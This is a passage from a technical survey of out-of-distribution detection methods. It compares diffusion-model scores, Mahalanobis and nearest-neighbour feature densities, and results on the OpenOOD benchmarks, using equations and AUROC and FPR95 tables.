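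*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* raises a different objection, that ratios, complexity corrections and regret all reduce a model to one or a few numbers per input and ignore everything else it has computed. Bomatter and colleagues likewise describe recent work as moving from pixel-space likelihoods towards the models' internal representations.

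## Do diffusion models and densities of learned features work better?

Replacing an older image model with a diffusion model does not make likelihood a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images. Diffusion models generate far more convincing images than Glow, but they can still assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Other quantities computed from a diffusion model usually detect unfamiliar images better than its likelihood does. The largest gains come from fitting a density to the features of a large pretrained network instead of to pixels. A plain Gaussian fitted to those features often works as well as a neural density model.

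### Likelihoods from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes each clean image x with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t\,\varepsilon$$

As the noise level t rises, α_t shrinks and β_t grows. A denoiser network, D(x_t, t), predicts the clean image from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

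The model's likelihood comes in two forms. One is a lower bound like the VAE's, with the noisy images in the role of codes. It consists mostly of denoising errors, weighted and added up over all noise levels, so an image that is easy to denoise gets a high likelihood. The other form uses the fact that the denoiser's output also gives the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. That gradient defines a smooth path from any image to pure noise, which makes the diffusion model a continuous flow:

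$$\log p(x) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

Here v is the velocity along the path, x_T is its end point and p_T is a Gaussian. The integral corresponds to a flow's volume term.

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and computed the bound, which had an AUROC of 0.091 on SVHN. This is close to the earlier results for Glow and the diffusion model of Kamkari and colleagues. *EigenScore* (2025) gives the familiar explanation that diffusion models often emphasise low-level statistics and neglect what an image depicts.

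### Several statistics of one model

Morningstar and colleagues kept the density model but used it to compute several statistics for each image. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the latent density and the volume term. Their method, density of states estimation, fits a second, much simpler density model to the statistics of the ID training images and flags any input whose values are rare under that model. Like the typicality test, which uses a single statistic, it can therefore flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

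Heng and colleagues applied this idea to the path that a diffusion model traces from an image to noise. Their method, DiffPath, has three steps:

1. Follow the path in about ten steps and record the noise that the network predicts at each.
2. Compute the overall size of these predictions, which measures how fast the path moves, and the size of the changes between them, which measures how much it bends.
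3. Fit a simple density to these numbers on ID images, and flag inputs with unusual values.

The network doesn't have to be trained on the ID data. When it was trained on ImageNet, speed alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.856, and bending alone reached 0.965.

The motivating example for DiffPath uses two Gaussians of equal spread, for which both statistics are proportional to the distance of the Gaussian's mean from the origin. Both statistics would therefore fail to distinguish two data sets whose means lie equally far from the origin in different directions. A fuller version of DiffPath combines six statistics.

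### Reconstruction error

Another detector adds noise to an image, lets the denoiser clean it up and measures the difference from the original. A model trained on faces should, one hopes, restore faces better than house numbers. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why this can fail even with a perfect denoiser. At any noise level, the average errors satisfy

$$\text{Err}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{Err}_{\text{ID}} = \big(V_{\text{OOD}} - V_{\text{ID}}\big) + M$$

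V_OOD is the error that an ideal denoiser for the OOD data would make on OOD images, and V_ID is the error that an ideal denoiser for the ID data would make on ID images. M is never negative and measures how much the two denoisers disagree on OOD images. If the OOD images are simple, V_OOD is small and can be below V_ID by more than M, in which case the OOD images have the lower error. The equation has the same structure as the entropy identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used for likelihoods, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy.

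A one-dimensional example shows the failure. Suppose ID inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the OOD input is 0. When the noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of 3, the denoiser cannot recover the original ID value, so it outputs a value near 0. The average squared error is then 0.90 for ID inputs and 0.09 for the OOD input. When the standard deviation is 0.3, the denoiser nearly always recovers the right ID value but moves the OOD input towards −1 or +1. The average squared error is then close to zero for ID inputs and 0.77 for the OOD input.

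### Uncertainty and symmetry

In that example, the denoiser's uncertainty remains informative. Under light noise, the variance of the clean value given the noisy one averages 0.23 for the OOD input and almost zero for ID inputs. Under heavy noise, the averages are much closer, at 0.91 for the OOD input and 0.90 for ID inputs. Javid and colleagues prove that, for this kind of two-branch data, the variance is larger on the OOD side at every noise level, but they don't prove how much larger.

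*EigenScore* turns this uncertainty into a detector. The covariance of the clean image follows from how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input:

$$\text{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The score uses the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which give the variance in the directions where the model is least certain. OOD images tend to have larger eigenvalues. Computing them is slow, taking about 7,000 network evaluations and 9.5 seconds per image.

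Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test symmetry instead. If photographs are about as common as their mirror images, the gradient s of the log-density should respond consistently when the image is flipped. The method transforms the noisy image with an operation g, computes the gradient, undoes the transformation and compares:

$$R(x_t, g) = \big\lVert g^{-1}s(g\,x_t) - s(x_t)\big\rVert^2$$

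The operations are flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and shifts by one pixel. Training enforces consistency only near the training data, so a large R suggests an unfamiliar image. The method needs data with roughly these symmetries, and the team warns that it may work poorly on strongly oriented images.

### DUO, and two tables that disagree

DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of the denoiser's internal sensitivity. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations of one intermediate layer respond, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of those responses. Javid and colleagues argue that later layers can cancel a response that is still visible in the intermediate layer. They choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates ID images from rotated and flipped copies of themselves. The final score is a weighted sum of reconstruction error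 and sensitivity, each standardised on ID images. None of these steps uses OOD data.

The AUROC values in the table come from the DUO and GEPC papers. LMD, another reconstruction method, masks parts of the image and fills them in with a diffusion model.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Rouzoumka and colleagues | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Javid and colleagues | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Javid | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Javid | Mean of 12 pairs, Javid |
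|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.752 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.693 |
| Reconstruction (DDPM-OOD) | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| Reconstruction (LMD) | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.771 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.784 |
| GEPC | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
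| DUO | | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. DUO's average stayed between 0.892 and 0.901 when its settings were changed. Every method except EigenScore and DUO performs close to chance when the two CIFAR sets are paired, and no method does well with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set.

The first two columns cover the same pair of data sets, but their results hardly agree. DDPM-OOD is worse than random guessing in one column and excellent in the other. For SVHN against CelebA, DiffPath's AUROC is 0.979 in the GEPC paper and 0.328 in the DUO paper.

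Different underlying networks are one likely cause, and the papers do not always identify them correctly. The GEPC table lists its likelihood results under a single model trained on CelebA. If so, swapping the ID and OOD sets would change the reported 0.574 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA to 0.426, but the table gives 0.814. The likelihoods must therefore come from more than one model, and the 0.091 matches the result Heng and colleagues got from a model trained on CIFAR-10.

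The main tables of both papers also lack a softmax baseline. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) provides one from ResNet-50 classifiers trained on each ID set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MSP scored 0.916 on SVHN and 0.885 on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, it scored 0.741 on CIFAR-10. DUO is clearly ahead on SVHN. On the near-OOD pairs, it is about level when CIFAR-10 is the ID set and behind when CIFAR-100 is. These figures come from separate experiments, and MSP, unlike DUO, needs labels.

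### The same scores on the same network

In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the score from that of the network, or backbone. They ran every score on the same trained networks, with the same preprocessing and data splits and with matched noise levels, and counted network evaluations. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the ID set, each against four other datasets, for 12 pairs. They repeated the comparison on two network designs, improved-diffusion and EDM, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CelebA.

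| Score | Evaluations per image | Improved, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | Improved, CelebA | EDM, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| CFS | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |

MSMA is an older method that records the size of the log-density gradient at several noise levels. On the EDM network trained on CIFAR-10, it is within about two points of DiffPath and GEPC. Changing only the network moves GEPC's results by up to 16 points and MSMA's by up to nine. A gap of a few points between two scores measured on different networks is therefore weak evidence that one is better. GEPC averaged 0.908 over nine pairs in its own paper, and its inventors, who had no reason to handicap it, also found these lower figures.

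The poor result for DDPM-OOD needs a different interpretation because the test is fair to methods that compare statistics with an ID reference, but much less fair to reconstruction. A network trained on CIFAR-10 should not be expected to restore faces better than CIFAR-10 photographs when faces are the ID set. If the detector ranks images by raw error from one shared network, its results on each pair and the reverse pair must average about 0.5.

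CFS, the team's own method, came first on all four networks, by between three and 14 points. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once, and records the mean and standard deviation of every channel in two hidden layers. With μ_j and v_j as the mean and variance of the j-th of these D numbers on ID images, the score for each layer is

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{v_j}$$

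and the detector averages the two layers. This is a Gaussian density over features that ignores correlations between them. The best use of the diffusion model in this comparison, in other words, was as a source of features.

### Distances in feature space as densities

The Mahalanobis distance does the same with a classifier's features and takes correlations into account. From labelled ID images, one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The distance from an input's features z to class c is

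$$d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

and the OOD score is the smallest of these distances. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against what is normal in that direction. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance in the first and 16 in the second.

This distance ranks inputs exactly as a density does. Under a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, the log-density is −d_c(z)/2 plus a constant, which is the same for every class because the classes share Σ. The class with the smallest distance therefore has the highest density. A full mixture would add the densities of all the classes, but the nearest class usually contributes most of the total.

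The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts a second distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c d_c(z) - d_0(z)$$

Here d_0 uses one mean and one covariance fitted to all the features, regardless of class. Multiplying by −1/2 gives a log-likelihood ratio, up to a constant, with the class-free Gaussian as the background model. Directions in which the classes do not differ have about the same variance in both Gaussians, so their contributions largely cancel. The result depends mostly on the directions that distinguish the classes, which should help with near-OOD inputs.

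The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption and uses the distance r_k(z) from z to its k-th nearest training example. If k of N examples lie within that distance, the estimated density is k/N divided by the volume of the ball. For m features the volume grows as r_k to the power m, so

$$\log \hat p(z) = \text{constant} - m\log r_k(z)$$

With 768 features, doubling the distance would lower the estimated density by a factor of about 10^231. That factor is too extreme to take literally, but the ranking depends only on the distance.

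### Why normalising features helps

The Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet transformers on NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet. A ViT with 84.5% classification accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while a SwinV2 with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all samples of a class have about the same length, as the typical-set argument implies. The ViT's features roughly followed this pattern, but the SwinV2's varied far more in length, both within and between classes. One shared covariance matrix cannot fit such data well, because it is too wide for classes with short vectors and too narrow for classes with long ones.

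As a result, the score partly measured the length of the feature vector. The longer an image's vector, the more OOD the image looked, whichever set it came from. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the features of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why the method often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which barely activate the network and so have short feature vectors. Short vectors help the energy score detect OOD images because it treats them as a sign of unfamiliar input, but they make this method more likely to miss such images.

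The remedy is to divide each vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Normalisation reduced the SwinV2's value from 0.26 to 0.12 on a measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared one. The ViT's value stayed at 0.05, so it had little to gain. Across 44 ImageNet models, normalisation consistently lowered FPR95, and a ConvNeXtV2-L reached 18.4% on NINCO. Normalisation discards any information carried by the length of the feature vectors, but that seems worthwhile for this score.

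### More flexible densities over features

A Gaussian is a crude description of features, so several teams have tried to replace or refine it. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a simple density q(z) and learn a correction:

$$p(z) \propto q(z)\,e^{-E_\theta(z)}$$

The correction energy E_θ is trained like the joint energy-based model, but on features. Sampling starts from the Gaussian instead of noise, and a penalty keeps the correction small. The complete detector, HEAT, adds up three scores corrected this way: a Gaussian mixture on the usual features, another on the features' spread across the image, and the classifier's energy score.

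The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC, with a ResNet-34 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% / 91.2% | 76.1% / 78.8% | 65.1% / 82.7% |
| Energy | 32.6% / 91.8% | 74.3% / 79.0% | 57.7% / 87.0% |
| Gaussian mixture (SSD+) | 35.1% / 93.3% | 66.2% / 81.3% | 49.7% / 88.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.0% / 93.7% | 69.2% / 81.4% | 55.0% / 84.7% |
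| HEAT | 23.5% / 94.8% | 63.9% / 83.0% | 34.4% / 92.6% |

Most of HEAT's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from combining scores. Correcting the Gaussian mixture alone lowered its FPR95 from 35.1% to 31.5%, and combining it with the other two corrected scores lowered FPR95 to 23.5%. The scores complement each other because they fail on different images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, the Gaussian mixture had an AUROC of 96.3%, against 88.9% for energy. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the mixture's AUROC was 73.6%, below both energy (76.9%) and MSP (76.6%).

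In *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024) trained an energy-based model on the features from scratch, without a Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 it slightly beat the Gaussian mixture, with an average AUROC of 93.5% against 93.3%. On CIFAR-100 it did badly on far-OOD images, accepting 63.0% of them at the usual threshold, against 28.3% for the Gaussian mixture. They attribute this to the sampling, which misses some clusters of features. A Gaussian's density also falls in every direction away from the data by construction, whereas an energy network has to learn this and needs plenty of data to do so. In the 2023 experiments, training on a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered the energy-based model's AUROC by 12 points and the Gaussian mixture's by 0.3.

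Normalizing flows on features have a mixed record. Kirichenko and colleagues found that they worked nearly perfectly for two ID sets but poorly for CIFAR-10. The earlier method ResFlow uses a flow to correct a Gaussian, much as HEAT uses an energy network to do so. Lafon and colleagues report that HEAT outperforms ResFlow and argue that a flow's invertibility limits what it can learn.

Ding and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion models also work on features. Bhuyan fitted them to features from three pretrained encoders: CLIP, a ResNet-50 and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Bhuyan also ran nearest neighbours on the same features, which isolates what the learned density adds. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. CIFAR-10C consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

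| Features | SVHN, diffusion | SVHN, neighbours | CIFAR-100, diffusion | CIFAR-100, neighbours | CIFAR-10C, diffusion | CIFAR-10C, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.841 | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.569 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.981 | 0.936 |

Nearest neighbours did better in seven of the nine comparisons, without any training. On CIFAR-100, the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of density, and DINOv2 gave the best results with both methods.

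Since each encoder has a weakness, Bhuyan combines them. The method converts each log-likelihood into the share of ID images that score lower, takes the smallest share across encoders and flags the image if that share is below a threshold. The combined detector scored 0.951 on SVHN, 0.942 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on CIFAR-10C, compared with 0.916, 0.862 and 0.885 for the CIFAR-10 classifier's energy score.

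Bhuyan proves that, at a fixed threshold, taking the minimum across encoders detects at least as many OOD images as the best single encoder. But it also raises more false alarms. With three independent encoders, keeping false alarms at 5% means lowering the threshold for each to about 1.7%, so the combination can perform worse than the best single encoder. Dropping the ResNet-50 improved results on SVHN and CIFAR-100. That encoder helps only on CIFAR-10C, whose images still show the known classes, so many users would not want them flagged.

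With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features scored 0.930. On a ResNet-50 trained only on CIFAR-100, MSP scored 0.741, energy 0.754 and Mahalanobis 0.483. Most of this difference probably comes from the DINOv2 encoder, which learned from far more images than the ResNet-50 did.

### Detection without labels

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) froze pretrained encoders and fitted two detectors to their features of unlabelled ID data. One detector is the Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all the data, which is the d_0 that the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts as background.

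The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\text{Tr}\,\nabla s(z)}$$

where s is the gradient of the log-density. For a standard Gaussian with m dimensions, s(z) = −z, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/m. Typical samples have a value near 1 and the centre has a value of 0, so T measures typicality. ReSCOPED flags values that are rare among ID features.

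The table gives AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, paired here with two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200 vs near-OOD, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200 vs near-OOD, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
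| Base | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

On the ImageNet pairs, a larger encoder added 18 points to the Mahalanobis score and 27 to ReSCOPED, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to less than one. A single Gaussian fitted to the largest encoder's features reached 0.970 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.880 for the best pixel-based diffusion score in the DUO comparison. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.983 as the encoder grew.

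The results include no softmax or energy baseline. "Label-free" describes only the detector's own training. Its encoder, DINOv3, learned from a huge image collection that probably contains many of the animals and objects used as OOD classes, so these classes are hardly new to it. Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise setting using SVHN against CelebA, so the method did use a little OOD data, although a wide range of settings worked about equally well.

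Results on text were similar but less consistent. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, to 0.903 with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. On sentences from film reviews, with other kinds of text as OOD data, BERT did slightly better than Qwen3, at 0.965 against 0.951. On the film reviews, ReSCOPED scored far below Mahalanobis with BERT, at 0.802, and matched it only with the largest Qwen3.

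## Which scores do best on the standard image benchmarks?

No score does best on every benchmark. With ordinary classifiers, the energy score usually beats MSP on far-OOD images but has little or no advantage on near-OOD ones. Most of the results so far come from papers that each chose their own networks and OOD sets. OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, compares about 40 methods under one protocol, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use its test sets.

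### The protocol

| ID set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

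ImageNet-1K is the full set of 1,000 classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection. NINCO has only 5,879 images, which its creators selected by hand. The reported AUROC for each group is a plain average over its data sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard. The results for the first three ID sets are also averaged over three training runs, while those for ImageNet-1K come from one pretrained network.

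Methods with adjustable settings must be tuned on reserved images, not on the test images. For the CIFAR sets, the benchmark reserves 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. For ImageNet-1K, it reserves 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Each method uses the settings that give the best AUROC on these images. This is much stricter than earlier practice, but the reserved OOD images come from the same collections as some of the test images, so tuning could still adapt to the general look of a collection.

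Zhang and colleagues also excluded some popular test sets, including the resized version of LSUN, because resizing had left artifacts that made the images trivial to detect. Resized LSUN was one of the six OOD sets in the 2020 energy experiments.

### Six scores on four ID sets

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
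| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |

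Energy beats maximum softmax probability (MSP) on far-OOD images for all four in-distribution datasets, by between 0.5 and 4.2 points. On near-OOD images, energy beats it only on CIFAR-100, by 0.6 points. The differences on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the variation between training runs. Energy and the maximum logit never differ by more than 0.6 points.

Ordinary temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen for calibration, does better than its simplicity suggests. On ImageNet-1K, it scores 77.14% on near-OOD images and 87.56% on far-OOD images. Its far-OOD gain over MSP is more than half of energy's, and it also beats MSP on near-OOD images, which energy does not.

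Of these six scores, nearest neighbours does best on far-OOD images for every ID set, but it scores almost five points below MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. The Mahalanobis score does badly except on CIFAR-10. Its relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, raises the near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 55.44% to 76.99%. This shows that a likelihood ratio between two crude densities can work much better than one of those densities alone.

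ReAct and ASH, which alter the features before computing the logits, do better still on ImageNet-1K. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH sets most activations to zero and rescales the rest. ASH reaches 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, but only 75.27% and 78.49% for CIFAR-10, well below MSP. Zhang and colleagues concluded from such reversals that no single method performs best on every benchmark.

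By 2025, some methods were learning from test images as they arrived. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of the features that have looked most likely to be OOD so far, and scores each new image by its similarity to the training data minus its similarity to this list. On CIFAR-100, its far-OOD AUROC was 93.64%, compared with 82.40% for nearest neighbours, but its near-OOD AUROC was only 82.10%. These results are not directly comparable with those of fixed scores, because an image's score depends on which images came before it. If OOD inputs were very rare, the list could fill up with unusual ID images.

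### FPR95 can reverse the comparison

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, whereas the first release, *OpenOOD*, treated ID as positive. FPR95 is therefore the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD in the newer benchmark, and the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID in the older one.

*OODD* gives FPR95 for energy on the newer benchmark, and *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) gives it for MSP. The two papers' CIFAR-10 results for nearest neighbours agree almost exactly, so they appear to calculate FPR95 the same way. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD averages, where lower is better.

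| ID set | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% / 31.7% | 61.3% / 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% / 58.7% | 55.6% / 56.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | 65.7% / 51.5% | 68.6% / 38.4% |

On CIFAR-10, energy's FPR95 on far-OOD images is ten points worse than MSP's, although its AUROC is slightly better. In the 2020 experiments, energy's FPR95 was 18 points better on average. *Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also reports a better FPR95 for energy, 54.7% compared with 66.4% for MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

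The choice of positive class probably explains much of this disagreement. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images depends on the ID images that look least familiar, while one that catches 95% of OOD images depends on the OOD images that look most familiar. Energy would do well with the first threshold and badly with the second if a minority of OOD images had very low energy. The 2020 results on Textures showed this pattern. The experiments also used different networks and OOD sets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

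*OODD* describes FPR95 with ID as the positive class, although its figures appear to follow the newer benchmark's calculation. FPR95 can differ widely between the two conventions. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Pasarkar and Dieng report an average FPR95 of 57.4% for MSP, while *CORE* (2026) reports 79.2%. The AUROCs are almost the same, at 78.6% and 78.2%, and the two papers share six OOD sets.

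### Convolutional networks and transformers

*CORE* compares 16 existing scores on several kinds of network. The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD sets. The first column uses CIFAR-100 as the ID set and the others use ImageNet-1K.

| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
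| ReAct | 80.4 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of ImageNet data | 81.5 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, all training data | 81.5 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 |
| *CORE* | 82.1 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

Energy beats MSP on both ResNets but trails it slightly on the two transformers, ViT and Swin. ASH is one of the better scores on ResNet-50 but does worse than guessing on ViT. In a ResNet, the final features come after a ReLU, so none are negative and many are close to zero. Unfamiliar images tend to produce a few very large values, which a method can remove. In these transformers, a normalisation step spreads the features evenly around zero, so removing the small ones destroys useful information.

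The Mahalanobis score shows the opposite pattern, rising from 63.6% on ResNet-50 to 87.9% on Swin. Nearest neighbours has an AUROC of only 44.8% on ViT in the main comparison in *CORE*, mainly because that comparison limits it to about 13 training images per ImageNet class. With the full training set, its AUROC rises to 77.8%.

More accurate classifiers are not always better at OOD detection. In the 2023 benchmark, the ViT and Swin networks classified ImageNet about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50, yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers in OOD detection. They suspect that researchers designed most scores with convolutional networks in mind. Pretraining on more data did help, and a linear classifier on DINOv2 features beat a supervised network of the same size in all their tests.

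*CORE* tries to work on both kinds of network by combining energy with a measure of what the predicted class leaves unexplained. It splits the feature vector z into a part along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$z_{\parallel} = \frac{z\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad z_{\perp} = z - z_{\parallel}$$

For each class, the method computes the average direction of this remainder on training images. A new image gets a high score if its remainder points in the average direction for its predicted class. The detector uses ID data to standardise this score and the negative energy, then adds the two.

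Averaged over five networks, energy alone scores 80.6%, the remainder alone 81.3% and their sum 84.9%. Combining them helps because the two scores are only weakly correlated. The remainder still affects the logits of the other classes, and therefore the energy, so the paper overstates its case in describing the remainder as invisible to scores based on logits. The gain from combining the scores disappears on the hardest CIFAR pair, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, where *CORE* scores 77.4% and energy 79.2%.

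Pasarkar and Dieng start from a measure of diversity and ask how much an image would increase the diversity of each class if it joined the training set. For large classes, the main part of their score simplifies to approximately

$$S(x) \approx \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K} p_c(x)^{\gamma}\left(2 - \frac{2\,(u_c\cdot h(x))^2}{\lambda_c}\right)$$

Here h(x) is the feature vector scaled to length one, u_c is the main direction of class c's features, and λ_c measures how strongly the class concentrates along it. The sum covers the K most probable classes, and γ controls how much their softmax probabilities matter. An image scores as unfamiliar if its features point away from the main directions of these classes. On some networks, the method also subtracts a similar score for the training set as a whole.

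On ImageNet-1K, this Vendi novelty score averages 88.5% across ResNet-50, ViT and Swin-T, compared with 81.7% for MSP. Two methods derived from ASH beat the Vendi score on ResNet-50. AdaScale, which chooses a scaling factor for each image, reaches 92.1%, and the simpler SCALE reaches 90.5%. On ViT, AdaScale falls to 82.5% and SCALE to 68.6%, while the relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised features scores highest at 88.1%.

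Much of the Vendi score's strength on ResNet-50 comes from weighting the classes by their softmax probabilities. Without the weighting, its AUROC falls from 89.3% to 85.0%. When Pasarkar and Dieng added the same weighting to the relative Mahalanobis distance, the two methods came within about a point of each other on all three networks. But the Vendi score is much faster. It takes 0.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 65 for the unweighted relative Mahalanobis distance.

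The paper's ImageNet average for nearest neighbours is not reliable enough to use. Its results for ResNet-50 and ViT are identical to the last digit, and the ResNet-50 results do not match those of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests a copying error.

### Training recipes

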